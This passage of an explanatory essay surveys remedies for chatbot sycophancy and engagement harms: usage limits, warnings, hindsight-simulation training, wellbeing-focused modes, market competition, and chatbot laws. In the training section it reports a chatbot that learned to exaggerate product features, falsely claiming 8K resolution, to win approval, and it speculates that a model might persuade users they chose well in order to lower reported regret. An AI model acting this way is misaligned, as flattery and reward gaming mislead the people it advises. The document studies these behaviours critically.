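Limits in one app also do little if the user can open another. Haavio and Kotakorpi cite theoretical work suggesting that markets are unlikely to solve self-control problems by themselves. A limit covering every assistant, set on the phone or the whole account, would be harder to evade.

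### Warnings

Choosing in advance does not help people who are unaware of the harm or underestimate it. As O'Donoghue and Rabin point out, they will make the same mistake ahead of time as in the moment. A simple tax would still reduce their use of the assistant, but information is the more direct remedy.

So far, the evidence on whether informing people helps is mixed. Labels about sycophancy changed what people thought of a chatbot without reducing its influence on them. Courses may work better. Allcott and colleagues mention a forthcoming experiment in which digital wellness programmes reduced college students' self-reported addictive behaviours. That is not yet evidence that courses would help with flattery, which people have to recognise in a particular answer.

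### Training on consequences

A company could also change what it rewards in training. People usually rate an answer before they know how things turned out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested a way to get a later judgement without waiting for it. The name stands for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. In the main experiment, the chatbot advised shoppers:

1. A shopper asks about three products. The chatbot can see a table of their features, but the shopper can't.
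2. The shopper buys one of the products or nothing.
3. A language model acting as a "world model" simulates what happens next. For example, the new television may lack the 8K resolution that the shopper wanted.
4. A rater who has seen the outcomes compares two such conversations and picks the better one.
5. Training makes answers like those in the preferred conversation more likely.

Standard training leaves out the third step, so the rating depends on what the shopper expects to happen, and the chatbot can raise those expectations by exaggerating. The simulated outcome depends on what the shopper bought, not on how the chatbot described it, which removes the reward for exaggerating. Liang and colleagues argue that this holds even if the world model is sometimes wrong.

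Language models mostly stood in for human shoppers and raters. A shopper scored 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying something unsuitable. For a suitable product, the score was the cheapest suitable price divided by the price paid, so paying $500 when the cheapest suitable product was $400 scored 0.8.

When the raters judged immediately, satisfaction rose throughout training while the shoppers' average score fell below zero, meaning the shoppers would have done better to buy nothing. When the raters saw the outcomes first, both satisfaction and the score rose, and the score ended up positive. In one example, the chatbot trained on immediate ratings told a shopper that two televisions had 8K resolution, while the one trained with hindsight correctly said that none did.

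The method also worked for advice on restaurants and courses. After training on shopping alone, the chatbot did better on general tests that covered false statements, sycophancy and privacy. In an online study, people who used the hindsight-trained chatbot made better choices and were more satisfied.

The chatbots were small models from 2023 and 2024, and a television's missing feature is easy to simulate. To apply the method to companionship, a company would need a world model that could predict whether a year of evening conversations will make somebody lose friends. The month-long trials have conflicting results even on whether loneliness rises or falls, so such predictions would be little better than guesses. For now, the method is much better suited to poor decisions after flattery than to slow changes in a person's life.

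*Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) proposes a broader change, in which companies offer at least one widely available mode that they train and evaluate for long-term wellbeing instead of approval of the next reply. Training would reward outcomes such as less regret and steady progress towards a person's goals. Users would choose whether the assistant acts as a "concierge" that does what they ask, a "collaborator" that thinks with them or a "coach" that challenges them. To avoid paternalism, the assistant would have to justify its objections, and the user could overrule it.

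Choosing the coach mode in advance is a form of commitment, so the proposal could help users who know they will want flattery later. It would help less if they could switch to the concierge mode with one tap. People who already think their assistant is objective have little reason to look for another mode.

Training such a model would be hard. It is difficult to tell which replies caused a distant result, which Anderson and colleagues describe as a "credit-assignment problem". If somebody leaves a job and regrets it six months and 300 conversations later, the company does not know which conversation to penalise. Training therefore tends to rely on immediate, plentiful signals such as approval. The model might also learn to lower reported regret by persuading people that they had chosen well. The shopping experiment avoided this because the chatbot could not change whether a television had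 8K resolution.

### Would more competition help?

If users could tell which assistant was better for them in the long run, they could switch to it, and companies would have to improve. *Addictive Platform Design* (Banchio, Decarolis and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can fail, using a model of a dominant social media platform and a rival. Each platform chooses how much harmful but engaging content to show. Some users are "rational", meaning that they allow for the harm when they choose a platform, and the rest are "naive" and ignore it.

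In an invented example, the dominant platform earns 10 per user if it shows as much harmful content as possible, but it then keeps only the naive users. Without a rival, it can keep everyone by cutting harmful content until it earns 7 per user. A rival makes rational users harder to keep, so to keep everyone the platform has to cut further, and it earns 5 per user.

| Rational users per 100 | Earnings without a rival: keep everyone / only the naive | Earnings with a rival: keep everyone / only the naive | Effect of the rival on users |
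|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 700 / 800 | 500 / 800 | None: naive users see the most harmful content either way |
| 40 | 700 / 600 | 500 / 600 | Worse: the platform gives up on rational users and stops holding back |
| 60 | 700 / 400 | 500 / 400 | Better: the platform cuts back further |

In the top row, the rational users who move to the rival gain nothing either, because the rival shows them as much harmful content as they will tolerate. The harm in the middle row occurs only if the dominant platform has a large enough advantage over its rival. Banchio and colleagues conclude that when few users are aware of the harm, weakening a dominant platform helps nobody. Raising awareness reduces harmful content, but may leave everyone on the dominant platform.

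This is a theoretical result about social media, and among chatbots it best fits those funded by advertising. But users who cannot recognise flattery resemble the naive users in the model, and a new rival could win them by flattering them more.

Changing how a company charges may be more reliable than adding rivals. In Bao's simulation, removing the smallest package helped viewers more than any of the time limits or breaks, probably because they had to decide about a longer stretch of viewing at once. The share who bought anything fell from 23% to 14%, while those who still bought spent $28.35 on average instead of $23.05. Removing the $9.99 package as well raised the gain per viewer from $0.46 to $0.57. A companion app that sold messages in small bundles could have a similar problem, and a monthly price would make people decide less often. The company would still profit from emotional attachment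 that keeps people subscribed.

### What the law requires

California's law on companion chatbots, which the governor approved in October 2025, mostly addresses deception and acute danger. The table sorts the main duties in the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025) by the problem they address:

| Duty of the company | Who is covered | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Say that the chatbot is not human, if a reasonable person could be misled | Everyone | Deception |
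| Maintain a protocol to prevent content about suicide and self-harm, and refer users at risk to crisis services | Everyone | Acute danger |
| Remind users at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human | Users the company knows are minors | Self-control and deception |
| Take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and suggestions | Users the company knows are minors | Acute danger |
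| Warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors | Everyone | Ignorance |

The break reminder is the only one of these duties aimed at self-control. A teenager who chatted from ten until one would see it just as they were leaving. The law does not restrict flattery or training for engagement, so a chatbot that follows these rules could still gradually displace a user's friends. Users injured by a violation can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

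Other states have taken a similar approach. According to *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by the Virginia legislature's technology commission (JCOTS), 34 states considered about 100 chatbot bills in 2026, and governors had signed 16 by the end of July. Most of the bills combine notices that the chatbot is not human with plans for crises and extra protection for minors. Some also restrict manipulative design or unpredictable rewards for minors, which comes closer to addressing the self-control problem. Congress had not passed a chatbot law by August, though the House had approved a bill that includes reminders for minors to take a break after three hours.

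JCOTS recommends going further in Virginia. Its options include break reminders every two hours for all users, a summary of use after each session, and a default model with limited sycophancy. Users would have to opt in to romantic features, and companies could not make leaving a chat harder than staying. The report acknowledges that there is little evidence that particular design features cause harm across the population, but argues that the severe cases justify acting anyway. The commission would review the data a year after any law passed.

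The EU's AI Act bans manipulative AI techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm, and it requires companies to make clear that a chatbot is an AI. The EU's Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, comes closer to addressing self-control problems. Banchio and colleagues recount that in February 2026 the European Commission reached a preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design broke that law, citing features such as infinite scroll and autoplay. In December 2025, China's internet regulator proposed rules for human-like chatbots that would require a reminder after two hours of continuous use, for adults as well as children. The draft would also ban companies from designing such services to replace social contact or encourage dependence.

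Courts can make companies pay for harm after it has happened. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury in K.G.M. v. Meta found that Meta and Google had designed their platforms negligently and awarded $6 million in damages. Allcott and colleagues say it was the first social media addiction case to reach trial, with thousands more pending. If companies expect to pay for the harm a feature does to its users, they have a reason to consider that harm when they design it, much as they would under a tax. But lawsuits are better suited to severe injuries that a jury can trace to a product. People are unlikely to sue over a loss of 0.05 standard deviations in social satisfaction, even if millions suffer it.

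The companies say they do not aim to maximise the time people spend with their assistants. Anthropic's constitution for Claude says the assistant should be engaging only in the way that a trusted person who cares about us is. In August 2025, OpenAI wrote that it cared more about whether people had done what they came to do than about time spent or clicks, and it introduced break reminders for long sessions. It added that it pays attention to whether people come back each day, week or month, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. Present bias can affect the decision to return as easily as the decision to stay, so a company could stop rewarding long sessions and still reward a habit that its users would like to break.
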